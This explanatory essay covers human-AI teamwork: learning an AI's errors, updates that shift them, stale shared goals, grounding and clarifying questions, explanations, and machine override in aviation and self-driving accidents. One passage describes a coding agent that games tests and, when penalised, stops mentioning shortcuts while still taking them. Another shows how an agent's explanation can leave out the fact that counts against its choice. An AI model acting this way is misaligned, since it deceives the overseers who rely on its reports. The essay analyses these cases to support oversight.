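Before the update, knowing where the agent's errors fell helped the team get eight more repairs right. After the update, that knowledge is out of date and makes the team do worse than the agent alone. Each new error among the repairs she accepts lowers the team's original score of 98 by one, so more than five such errors put the team below the agent's 93.

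*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn where an AI fails, which the paper calls its error boundary. Participants decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could instead press a button that found the right answer but earned nothing. They could therefore do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Each version of the game had 25 online participants, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

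People generally improved with practice. One participant first learned to reject the advice on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that Marvin failed on all small circles. Teams scored higher when one combination of features described the errors than when two did, and lower when the objects had more features. An AI's usefulness to a team therefore depends on more than its accuracy.

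Inconsistent errors were harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in one group and never outside it, more people made the right choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85% of the group and also on 15% of all other objects, the share making the right choice stayed near 50%. This may be partly because people had less to gain from learning the pattern. Accepting advice outside the group earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent instead of 4.

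Unlike the button, which always gave the right answer, a developer who takes over a repair can get it wrong. If she got only half of the refund repairs right, as the agent did before its update, the team would score 80 + 10 = 90, no better than the agent alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) notes that early experiments found benefits from accurate mental models, but not consistently.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) shows one reason for this. The study taught people which kinds of question a language model tended to get wrong. The lessons helped them predict the model's failures but did not make their answers more accurate when they worked with it. The researchers point out that someone can be right not to rely on the model and still be unable to answer the question.

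Better models may also have fewer error patterns for people to learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, and sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns. But if newer agents' errors are more scattered, people will find it harder to learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

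### Do updates undo what people have learned?

In a 2019 companion study, summarised in *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate AI could lower a team's performance if it failed on cases where users had learned to trust it. They measured backward compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the refund example, the updated agent gets 83 of those 90 repairs right, so its compatibility is 92%, but the team still loses seven points.

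Updates to current language models also move errors around. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three sets of questions:

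| Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format. Xu and Wu chose test sets in which the models answered many questions correctly only some of the time, so routine work would probably show smaller shifts. They tested no human teams, so their results show that updates introduce new errors, but not how well users cope with them.

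No single warning sign works for all of these errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the new model's confidence best predicted them on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for code and harder mathematics. Updates seem especially likely to make models worse at meeting requirements that users leave unstated. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), models were almost twice as likely to become much worse at meeting a requirement after an update if the prompt did not mention it. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim.

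A developer can therefore protect herself a little by writing down the behaviour she relies on. After an update, she should also recheck some of the work she normally accepts, as well as the work she distrusts. If seven of 80 repairs are wrong and she can recognise an error, checking ten at random gives her a 62% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 raises that chance to 88%.

### Why do shared goals go stale?

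Shared goals, like standing instructions, can outlast their purpose even when the agent stays the same. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied this in two teams and in their own work with agents during 2026.

The first was a small scientific team that analysed biological data and kept its plans, definitions and notes where both people and agents could read them. Members sometimes gathered around an agent session to decide how an analysis should work, and once three people gave three different answers to the same question. The shared files left out much of the discussion that resolved such differences. Colleagues who took over agent-written code could see what it did but not always why.

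The second was a machine-learning team, and seven of its members took part. They planned in two-week cycles and met regularly. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective but have different views of its priorities or of what would count as success, and they often found out only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by increasing the amount of code and analysis, so each person understood a smaller share of the team's work.

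Lindley and colleagues had tried to avoid such problems in their own shared workspace, the Assembly, by writing their goals and specifications in files that agents consulted first. But the files often stayed the same while the team's ideas developed in meetings and in sessions with agents, so everyone could read a goal but could not tell from the file whether the team still held it. The workspace held transcripts of 186 meetings, too many for people to know easily which parts an agent was using, and it did not hold records of the agent sessions.

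They describe the resulting cycle as build, act, drift and rebuild. Suppose the developer's team decides to keep the shop's old checkout page working while it tests a new one, and records this as a goal (build). The agent makes every change compatible with both pages (act). A month later the team decides in a meeting to drop the old page, but nobody edits the file (drift). The agent keeps adding code to support the old page until someone asks whether the goal still applies and the team updates it (rebuild).

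Checking every goal before every action would take too long, and some differences in interpretation are harmless or even useful. Lindley and colleagues recommend checking at "consequential moments", when an action depends on something that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Examples would be deleting the old page's customer records or handing the project to a colleague.

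Labelling each goal as current or superseded would help, but the label can become outdated too. Recording the reason for each goal may work better. For example, "Keep the old page working until the test of the new one ends" lets a reader, or an agent with access to the test results, work out whether the goal still applies.

The framework is untested. Lindley and colleagues developed it partly from these three small cases, one of which was their own workplace, and used AI to help analyse the two team studies. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning software teams to record either each goal alone or each goal with a reason and an end condition. They would then compare how much work agents did towards goals the team had dropped, and how long people spent maintaining the files.

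### How can researchers measure a shared model?

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do or how they answer questions. Suppose they ask the developer and the agent whether the agent can do each of ten jobs. Both say yes to all ten, but the agent fails at three. Their models are 100% similar but only 70% accurate. A measure of agreement alone would miss the three mistakes they share.

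*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes other measures that allow for specialised roles. Researchers can test each member only on what their own role requires, or test whether members understand each other's roles. Human teams tend to gain this understanding of each other's roles as they work together, and teams that gain it tend to perform better. Researchers can also ask members how well they think they understand each other, but this measures their impression rather than their knowledge.

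When the review appeared, no study had measured the models of both the human and the AI members of a team. Some experiments had not measured shared models at all, and one treated the presence of a shared display as evidence that people had a shared picture of the task. Language models have made it easy to question the AI as well, but GPT-4's results suggest that its answers may predict its behaviour poorly.

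A better test would compare predictions with what happens. Before each step, researchers could ask the developer what the agent will do next, and ask the agent whether the developer will accept the result. Asking may change how people think about the agent, so the study would also need a group that gets no questions.

Reading a team's conversation is less intrusive. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used language models to record what team members seemed to believe in six dialogues and to detect mismatches between those beliefs. The models handled simple cases but made systematic errors when the dialogue required spatial reasoning or contained hesitations and false starts. Such a system could flag possible misunderstandings, but people would need to check them.

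### Does more mutual modelling always help?

When a person and an agent each infer what the other believes and intends, researchers call it mutual theory of mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied it in a fast cooking game based on Overcooked. The analysis covers 68 people, each of whom made burgers with two versions of an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. One version had an extra module that inferred the player's intentions from their actions and messages. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to four groups that differed in who could send messages. The table shows the average of participants' best scores:

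| Who could send messages | People | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Teams with two-way messages scored about 8% lower than teams with none, averaged over the two agents. Participants said sending messages added to their workload, and most found the agent's messages hard to follow while playing. But nearly everyone who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, so sending them can't explain much of the difference. Having to watch for incoming messages may have mattered more, and differences in skill could also have contributed because the groups were so small.

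The module had no significant effect on the score in games with people, although it had raised the agent's average from 115.5 to 136 in earlier games with a rule-based partner. People may have adapted to either version, making up for what the agent without the module failed to infer. They felt that the agent with the module understood them better (p < 0.001), though the effect was small. So feeling understood is not good evidence that a team performs better.

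The scores fell with two-way messaging and not with the module, so they don't support Yin and colleagues' suggestion, based on these results, that pretending an AI has a theory of mind might hinder collaboration. The finding about messages may apply only to fast games in which players can see each other move. Someone working with a coding agent usually has time to read messages, and can't predict what the agent will do by watching it move. Even in the game, participants who read the agent's messages said the messages helped avoid duplicate work.

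In slower work, agents may model their teammates too little. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* reports tests in which models sometimes failed to ask for critical information that a teammate had, or overlooked a job that nobody owned. When they failed to share information or take initiative, they had recognised the problem in only 12% to 20% of cases. A better representation of what teammates know could help with such failures, but it would help less when a model recognises a bad request, objects and then gives in.

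Using more agents to interpret what a person wants may help less than expected. If three copies of a model each misread a teammate 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested whether such errors are independent, using the cooperative card game Hanabi. Some teammates are harder to read than others, and this alone made shared errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as independence would predict. With Claude Opus 5.5, shared errors were a further 1.66 times as common. If three copies of an agent agree about what the developer meant by an ambiguous instruction, they may all have misread it in the same way, so asking her would be a better check than adding a fourth copy.

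## Why does a shared language matter for explaining decisions?

When an agent asks a developer what she meant by an ambiguous instruction, her answer helps only if they both understand the question and the answer in the same way. Sharing a word like "customer" isn't enough. They have common ground only once they have established that, in this project, it means someone who has paid for an order and not everyone with an account. The developer needs that common ground to understand the agent when it explains a decision by saying, "I left out 900 accounts because they don't belong to customers", but understanding this reason doesn't tell her whether it is true.

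A common vocabulary is the easy part of sharing a language, because language models learn their words from people, and people seem to pick up some words from the models.

### How do people establish what they mean?

In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build common ground through a process called grounding. One person might say "change the blue button". The other checks what this means ("the one at the top?"), the first corrects the misunderstanding ("no, the one at the checkout"), and the second acknowledges the correction by saying "got it" or by changing the right button. According to the summary of the theory in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people look for positive evidence that the other person has understood, and move on when the understanding is good enough for their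 purpose. They also try to keep their joint effort low. It is often quicker to say something rough and let the other person ask than to compose a perfect message.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. A "director" described 12 baskets in a typed chat, and a "matcher" picked them out from a set of 16 and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. The 32 pairs of people improved from about 80% correct to over 90% while using fewer words. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", which would mean little to anyone else.

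Pairs of a person and GPT-5.2 did not improve. When the model was the director, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by an average of 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to its descriptions. However, the researchers had turned off its extended reasoning so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up tests with reasoning on, two copies of the model paired with each other still got at least 92% right in the last round. The researchers ran each of these tests at most twice, and none included people.

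Sharing words did not guarantee success in an experiment by Poelitz and colleagues either. They had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, in which one partner told the other where to place patterned pieces. Some people adopted the model's ID numbers for the pieces, but the pairs did not become more accurate over four puzzles. When the partner giving instructions couldn't see the board, the pairs made more mistakes and did less checking and repairing. In earlier research, pairs of people had done more checking and repairing in that situation. One person asked the model, "is that right?" It replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece.

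### How can a fluent agent do the wrong thing?

Suppose a fault in an online shop charged 40 customers twice on Tuesday, a day when 3,100 people placed orders. The shop's developer tells her agent, "Send a $10 voucher to the customers affected by Tuesday's fault." The agent answers, "I'll send a $10 voucher to everyone affected by Tuesday's fault." She tells it to go ahead, and it sends vouchers to all 3,100 people, costing $31,000 instead of $400.

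The agent acknowledged her offer only by repeating her words, so the exchange looks like successful grounding even though the reply would have been the same whichever group the agent meant. If it had written, "I'll send vouchers to the 3,100 people who ordered on Tuesday, which will cost $31,000", she would have spotted the mistake. An agent can state its interpretation like this even when it has not detected any ambiguity, so it is useful for standing instructions to require it.

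Similar misunderstandings occur in real work. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compared two coding agents whose instructions gave a range of 7 to 50 for the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio measures how clearly a signal stands out. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, treating the detection threshold as an unstated minimum. Codex used 7 and recorded one missed detection, for a signal with a ratio of 7.97. Neither agent mentioned that the instruction was open to interpretation.

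*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced such ambiguity into 51 data-analysis tasks. One task originally asked for a prediction of "count" in data on bicycle hire. The altered version asked for "value", which could equally well mean either of two columns. Five agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks and never pointed out the ambiguity. Guessing between two columns would be wrong about half the time, so the bigger failure was that the agents didn't say they had made a choice.

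The agents recovered much of the lost performance when they could ask one question before starting. But Stoisser and colleagues found no combination of model and instructions that made them ask only when they needed to. Agents encouraged to ask also did so on clear tasks, while those given more cautious instructions went back to guessing on ambiguous ones.

### Do language models check what people mean?

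Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of real conversations and had it write the next turn in place of the person who was teaching, supporting or trying to persuade the other. Its turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns and the model in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3%, and the model never did.

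The paper concludes that training on people's preferences erodes grounding, but its figures for one open model are mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16% after this training, while acknowledgements, which express understanding, rose from 12% to 19%.

A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined logs of people's chats with AI assistants. The assistants asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, a third of the users' rate, and users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of theirs. Human assistants in a comparison set also asked for clarification in 2% of turns, but users corrected them in only 3%. A low rate of clarifying questions therefore does not by itself show poor grounding, although the two sets involved different tasks. Misunderstandings also tended to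 persist. In one set of chats, the probability that a user's message tried to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the previous one had too.

Current models can learn much of what a client wants when they are told to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs and instructed agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. In separate runs, each agent then answered questions about what the client wanted and built the software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because partly correct answers earn some credit, while a single failed test fails the whole task. Across nine models, those with better answers also built more working software (r = 0.89), though a stronger model would probably do better at both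 anyway. Because the agents were told to ask, these results don't show whether they would have recognised the need to ask on their own.

According to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), something becomes common ground only after both parties have given enough evidence that they understand and accept it. When an agent keeps notes between sessions, a note such as "customers are people who have paid" does not show whether the developer confirmed this definition or the agent inferred it.

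### Do questions before the work help?

The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues observed in 2026 had its agent ask team members structured questions, one at a time, before it did any analysis. The team called this a question loop. The members' answers went into a specification that recorded the research questions, terms, constraints and decisions for the agent to follow.

Because members often worked through these loops together, one question drew three different answers from three colleagues. If only one had answered, the agent would have received a clear instruction and no sign that the others disagreed. Members said they left these sessions with a common language and a better idea of which questions mattered. But the team could agree on why it wanted an analysis done a certain way and still give the agent only the final answer. The evidence comes from four participants' accounts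 and five observed sessions, with no comparison group.

Answering an agent's questions may also make people check its work less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three pieces of advice each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one.

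| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of wrong answers almost as much as acceptance of correct ones. Part of the increase was reasonable, because the answers now matched people's stated preferences. But 60% of people who had answered questions accepted a wrong answer when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic. They may have taken a question about installation as a sign that the assistant had dealt with installation properly. A team that uses question loops should still check the finished analysis against its original requirements, especially on the points it discussed with the agent.

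### What does an explanation have to contain?

Even when two parties use words in the same way, one may think the other's decision is wrong because they have different information. In model reconciliation, an explanation is the smallest set of changes to the listener's model needed for the decision to make sense to them. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati set out the foundations of this approach in 2021.

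Suppose that the agent has to copy the shop's order records to an archive. The developer expects it to use server A, which takes 10 minutes. Instead it goes through servers B and C, which takes 25. The agent's model contains three facts that hers lacks: server A is down, the firm no longer allows customer data on an outside service that would take 15 minutes, and the archive has a new disk. The agent can work out what to tell her as follows:

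1. It lists the differences between its own model and its representation of hers.
2. It adds these differences to her model, first one at a time, then in pairs, and so on.
3. Each time, it works out which route would now look best to her.
4. It stops when that route is the one it chose, and tells her the facts it added.

| Facts added to her model | Server A | Outside service | Servers B and C | Best route in her model |
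|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 15 min | 25 min | Server A |
| Server A is down | Unavailable | 15 min | 25 min | Outside service |
| The outside service is off limits | 10 min | Unavailable | 25 min | Server A |
| The archive has a new disk | 10 min | 15 min | 25 min | Server A |
| Server A is down and the outside service is off limits | Unavailable | Unavailable | 25 min | Servers B and C |

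"Server A is down" would, on its own, leave her wondering why the agent didn't use the outside service. She needs both facts, but the agent can leave out the disk. The search quickly gets longer as the number of differences grows, because 20 differences can form more than a million sets.

The agent also needs an accurate model of what she knows. If she already knows that the outside service is off limits, the first fact is enough. They also need a shared understanding of the word "down". If the agent means only that server A refused its connection, but she takes it to mean that the server has crashed, she may restart a working machine.

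An explanation of this kind shows that the decision follows from the agent's model, but not that the model is right. If server A refused the connection because the agent's password had expired, the explanation would still make the longer route look sensible, even though getting a new password would be better.

### Can the person correct the agent's model?

In the password case, the agent's model needs correcting, not the developer's. According to Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, earlier methods usually assumed that either the person or the robot began with a correct model. Their framework assumes that neither does. Each party uses what it knows to plan its own actions and to predict the other's, and the aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

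gap between what the person expects the robot to do and what it plans + gap between what the robot expects the person to do and what she plans

A conversation starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not predict. In the second case, the robot tells her what it expected and what it observed, and asks about the difference. A language model uses her answer to identify which fact is missing and who lacks it. If the robot lacks it, the system updates the robot's model and the robot tells her what has changed. If she lacks it, the robot tells her the fact and asks her to repeat it to confirm she has understood.

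A coding agent could work the same way. It sees the developer log in to server A and tells her it had expected her to avoid the server, which it had recorded as down. She replies that the server is fine but the agent's password has expired. The agent corrects its record and, once it has a new password, returns to the 10-minute route.

Moorman and colleagues describe how to build such a system but report no test results. They propose an experiment in which a person and a robot organise a dinner party, each starting with facts that the other may lack. All these facts would be true, so the experiment would test whether the two can fill gaps in each other's knowledge but not whether they can correct false beliefs. The sum measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it could be zero even if the developer and the agent both wrongly believed that server A was down.

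Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, did test a simpler two-way exchange. They analysed 69 people, each of whom sorted ten shapes with a computer agent. The person saw each shape's brightness, angle and size, while the agent had its brightness and colour, so neither had all the information. They took turns to propose one of three names for a shape, which the other could accept or reject. One version of the agent accepted a new name with probability

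min(1, fit of the proposed name / fit of the current name)

where "fit" is how probable the agent's own category for the shape is under that name. If the proposed name fitted half as well as the current one, the agent accepted it half the time.

The researchers then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the agent's final names matched those that a model with both sets of information would give. The selective agent scored 0.77 and an agent that rejected every name scored 0.47, so people's names carried useful information. But an agent that accepted every name scored 0.72, which was not significantly different from the selective agent's score. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from a person's words, but not that it learns more by weighing them against its own evidence. People's own sorting did not improve significantly more with the selective agent than with the one that rejected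 every name (p = 0.077).

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Moghaddam and Alipour conclude from their review that explanations do more to make people accept an AI's advice than to help the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. They also conclude that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make the advice easy to check. Research summarised by Zheng and colleagues found that explanations can increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations.

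As with an agent's actions, checking an explanation is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose that 10% of an agent's repairs are wrong, that each wrong repair wastes an hour of a developer's time, and that she catches half of the wrong ones when she checks. Each check then saves her three minutes on average. If the agent explains that it changed a date because the payment service expects the day first, checking isn't worthwhile if she needs five minutes to find the service's documentation and confirm this, but it is if the explanation links to the relevant line and she needs only one minute.

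An experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues describe, fits this account. Explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But sources can reveal only some kinds of error. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, the sources were accurate, and participants could find the errors only by comparing the answer with their requirements.

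Many studies tested explanations that merely justify an answer, and other designs have done better. Moghaddam and Alipour cite work in which descriptions of an AI's overall behaviour helped people decide when to rely on it. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims. So asking people to think about an answer after they receive it may encourage checking, although asking for their preferences beforehand seems to discourage it. Designs that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance, but users tend to rate them less favourably, so a company that relies on user ratings may drop them.

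Model reconciliation is also selective, and gives the developer specific facts she can check, such as whether server A is down. However, it assumes that the agent chose the best option according to its own model. If the agent chose badly, it might still make its choice look good by giving a few true facts and omitting the one that counts against it. For example, it might say that server A is down but not that it will be back in two minutes, which would make waiting quicker than the 25-minute route. The developer can guard against this by asking what would have made another route better.

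### What happens when people put pressure on explanations?

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and people may read this text as an explanation of what the model does. But training can change the text without improving the behaviour. For example, a coding agent might sometimes write code that recognises the tests instead of repairing the fault. If its maker penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions such a shortcut, the agent may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

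The agent can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of the text, and training can reinforce either. Suppose it took 20 shortcuts per 100 repairs before the penalty and mentioned 15 of them, then took 18 per 100 afterwards and mentioned five. Mentions fell by two-thirds but shortcuts by only a tenth, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from five to 13. Anyone who counted only mentions would greatly overestimate the improvement.

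Ordinary feedback could put weaker pressure on explanations. If raters slightly prefer confident explanations to ones that admit doubt, training on their choices can amplify that preference, as it can amplify a preference for agreeable answers. Users would then see fewer expressions of doubt and might check the agent's work less, even if it made as many mistakes as before.

### What can people use an agent's account of itself for?

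An agent's account is most useful when people can compare it with something else. Before the agent acts, the developer can compare its stated plan with what she meant, as she could have done with the 3,100 vouchers. After it acts, she can use its account to find facts worth checking, such as the state of server A.

She can also test a reason the agent gives. If the agent took the longer route because server A was down, it should take the shorter one when the server is working. She can run the same job in a test copy of the system with server A available. If the agent still takes the longer route, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it takes the shorter one, the result supports the explanation, though one test cannot rule out other reasons.

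An agent's silence is poor evidence that it did nothing wrong, particularly if its training penalised it for mentioning wrongdoing. To find out what it did, the developer should check the commands it ran and the files it changed, using records that the agent cannot edit. These records won't show why it acted as it did, but they don't depend on the agent's own account.

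## When should a person or a machine be able to overrule the other?

Records can show what an agent did, but preventing harm requires the power to stop an action in time. In most systems only the person has this power. A developer can stop her coding agent, and an airline pilot can switch off the autopilot. People and agents influence each other, and some researchers argue that each should also be able to intervene in the other's actions.

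### The argument for letting machines intervene

Lawless complains that discussions of human-AI interaction cover how people can step in but overlook the need for a machine to intervene when a person is "dysfunctional". His argument has four steps:

1. People in control sometimes fail badly because they are unconscious, distracted, confused or intent on harm.
2. A machine could detect some of these failures in time.
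3. The machine could then take over, or block the action, and prevent the harm.
4. A machine should therefore be able to overrule a person, just as a person can overrule a machine.

The conclusion can be false even if the first three statements are true, because a machine that can take over will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong. The argument also needs the premise that mistaken interventions do less harm than justified ones prevent. Lawless says the technology is available today but gives no error rates for it.

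*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article, takes the opposite view, that AI must leave ultimate control to the person, who is the one held accountable. The pilots' union ALPA likewise says in *Enabling New Airspace Features for a More Complex and Growing NAS* (2025) that the pilot should remain "the ultimate authority". Yet the opinion article concedes that human oversight does not always lead to better outcomes. It adds that when autopilots arrived, some specialists suggested that computers should monitor pilots, because people are so poor at monitoring computers.

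Europe's aviation safety agency has taken a position between these two. According to Drogoul and Palanque, the agency's plan for AI lets the operator override even full automation, and reserves the most advanced level for when the operator is incapacitated.

### Would machine intervention have prevented these accidents?

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French air accident investigators, he changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting the aircraft accepts. The autopilot stayed on as the aircraft descended for just over ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A warning to pull up sounded 25 seconds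 before impact, but the warning system could not take control of the aircraft.

This case supports Lawless better than his others. Software could have compared the selected altitude with the height of the mountains and refused the setting, without judging the co-pilot's state of mind. But the co-pilot would presumably have cancelled this protection if pilots were able to, and if they weren't, a fault in it might leave a healthy crew unable to control their aircraft.

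The cockpit door raised the same problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that intruders could not force, and on this flight the door kept the captain out. BEA considered designs that would let crew members unlock it from outside, for example with fingerprints. It recommended none of them because they weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit, and because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat. Its 11 recommendations dealt with medical checks, confidentiality and support for pilots, not automatic intervention.

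In the second case, a US Marine Corps pilot was trying to land an F-35B in heavy rain in September 2023 when the jet's main displays and communications cut out (Marine Corps Times, *Marine pilot loses command after ejecting from F-35B that kept flying*, 2024). He ejected safely. The empty jet flew on for 11 minutes and 21 seconds and crashed about 64 nautical miles away (Graham, *2nd Marine Aircraft Wing releases command investigation into F-35B Lightning II*, 2024). FlightGlobal reports that investigators concluded the jet had still been flyable and blamed the pilot for ejecting unnecessarily.

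Lawless doesn't say what the machine should have done. Blocking the ejection would have kept a pilot in a $100 million aircraft that he could still fly, but a system that wrongly blocked an ejection would probably kill someone. Taking over after the ejection is much easier to defend, because nobody is left on board to overrule. The jet could already stabilise its flight automatically (Newsday, 2024). Software that also steered it away from people might have made the crash less dangerous, if that software had kept working through the electrical failures.

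In the third case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its preliminary report that the car's sensors had registered her about six seconds before impact. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) notes that Uber expected its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene if necessary. The system had no way of alerting her to brake, and the NTSB's final report found that she had been looking at her phone.

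Emergency braking would probably have made a large difference. The car was travelling at 43 miles an hour (about 19 metres a second) and was roughly 25 metres from Herzberg when the software identified the need to brake. Braking hard, at a typical 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop. It would have hit her at about 10 miles an hour, ignoring the brief delay before brakes take full effect.

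Lawless attributes the death to the car and its operator acting independently of each other. Two-way intervention could have helped, since an alert might have made Vasquez look up, and an attentive driver might have braked. But the software was already driving, so it did not need authority over a person to brake. Its engineers had taken away its option to do so.

### How does a fighter jet overrule its pilot?

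The best working example of machine intervention is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. Tight turns can drain the blood from a pilot's brain. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system rolled it upright and pulled it into a climb.

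Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path from its position and movement and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it waits until almost the last moment when the aircraft could still escape. Then it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G and returns control to the pilot.

Test pilots helped engineers choose when the collision avoidance system should take control of the aircraft, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. From this, the engineers learned how late the system had to act for pilots not to find it a nuisance. The time between that point and the last possible escape is the "nuisance budget". If pilots object to any takeover earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last possible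 escape, for example, the system has 1.5 seconds to act.

The ground collision avoidance system's priorities are, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the mission, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would soon switch off a system that constantly interrupted them. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that such a system should disable itself if it cannot verify its orientation sensors' readings.

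Pilots can also overrule the system by turning it off or by cancelling a recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as a takeover approaches, so it should not come as a surprise. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust the system too much, or use the arrows to judge how low they can go, might fly more dangerously.

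Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the two counts date from different times. Both organisations helped develop the system, and some of these pilots might have recovered without it. But the system also did well in tests, making 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights with no failures, according to Shapiro.

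Auto GCAS works partly because it only has to detect that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, not determine whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken. It also acts so late that a pilot still in control would normally have pulled up already. Airliners are harder to protect in this way because they climb less well than fighters, so the software may have to choose between climbing straight ahead and turning.

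### What if the machine is wrong?

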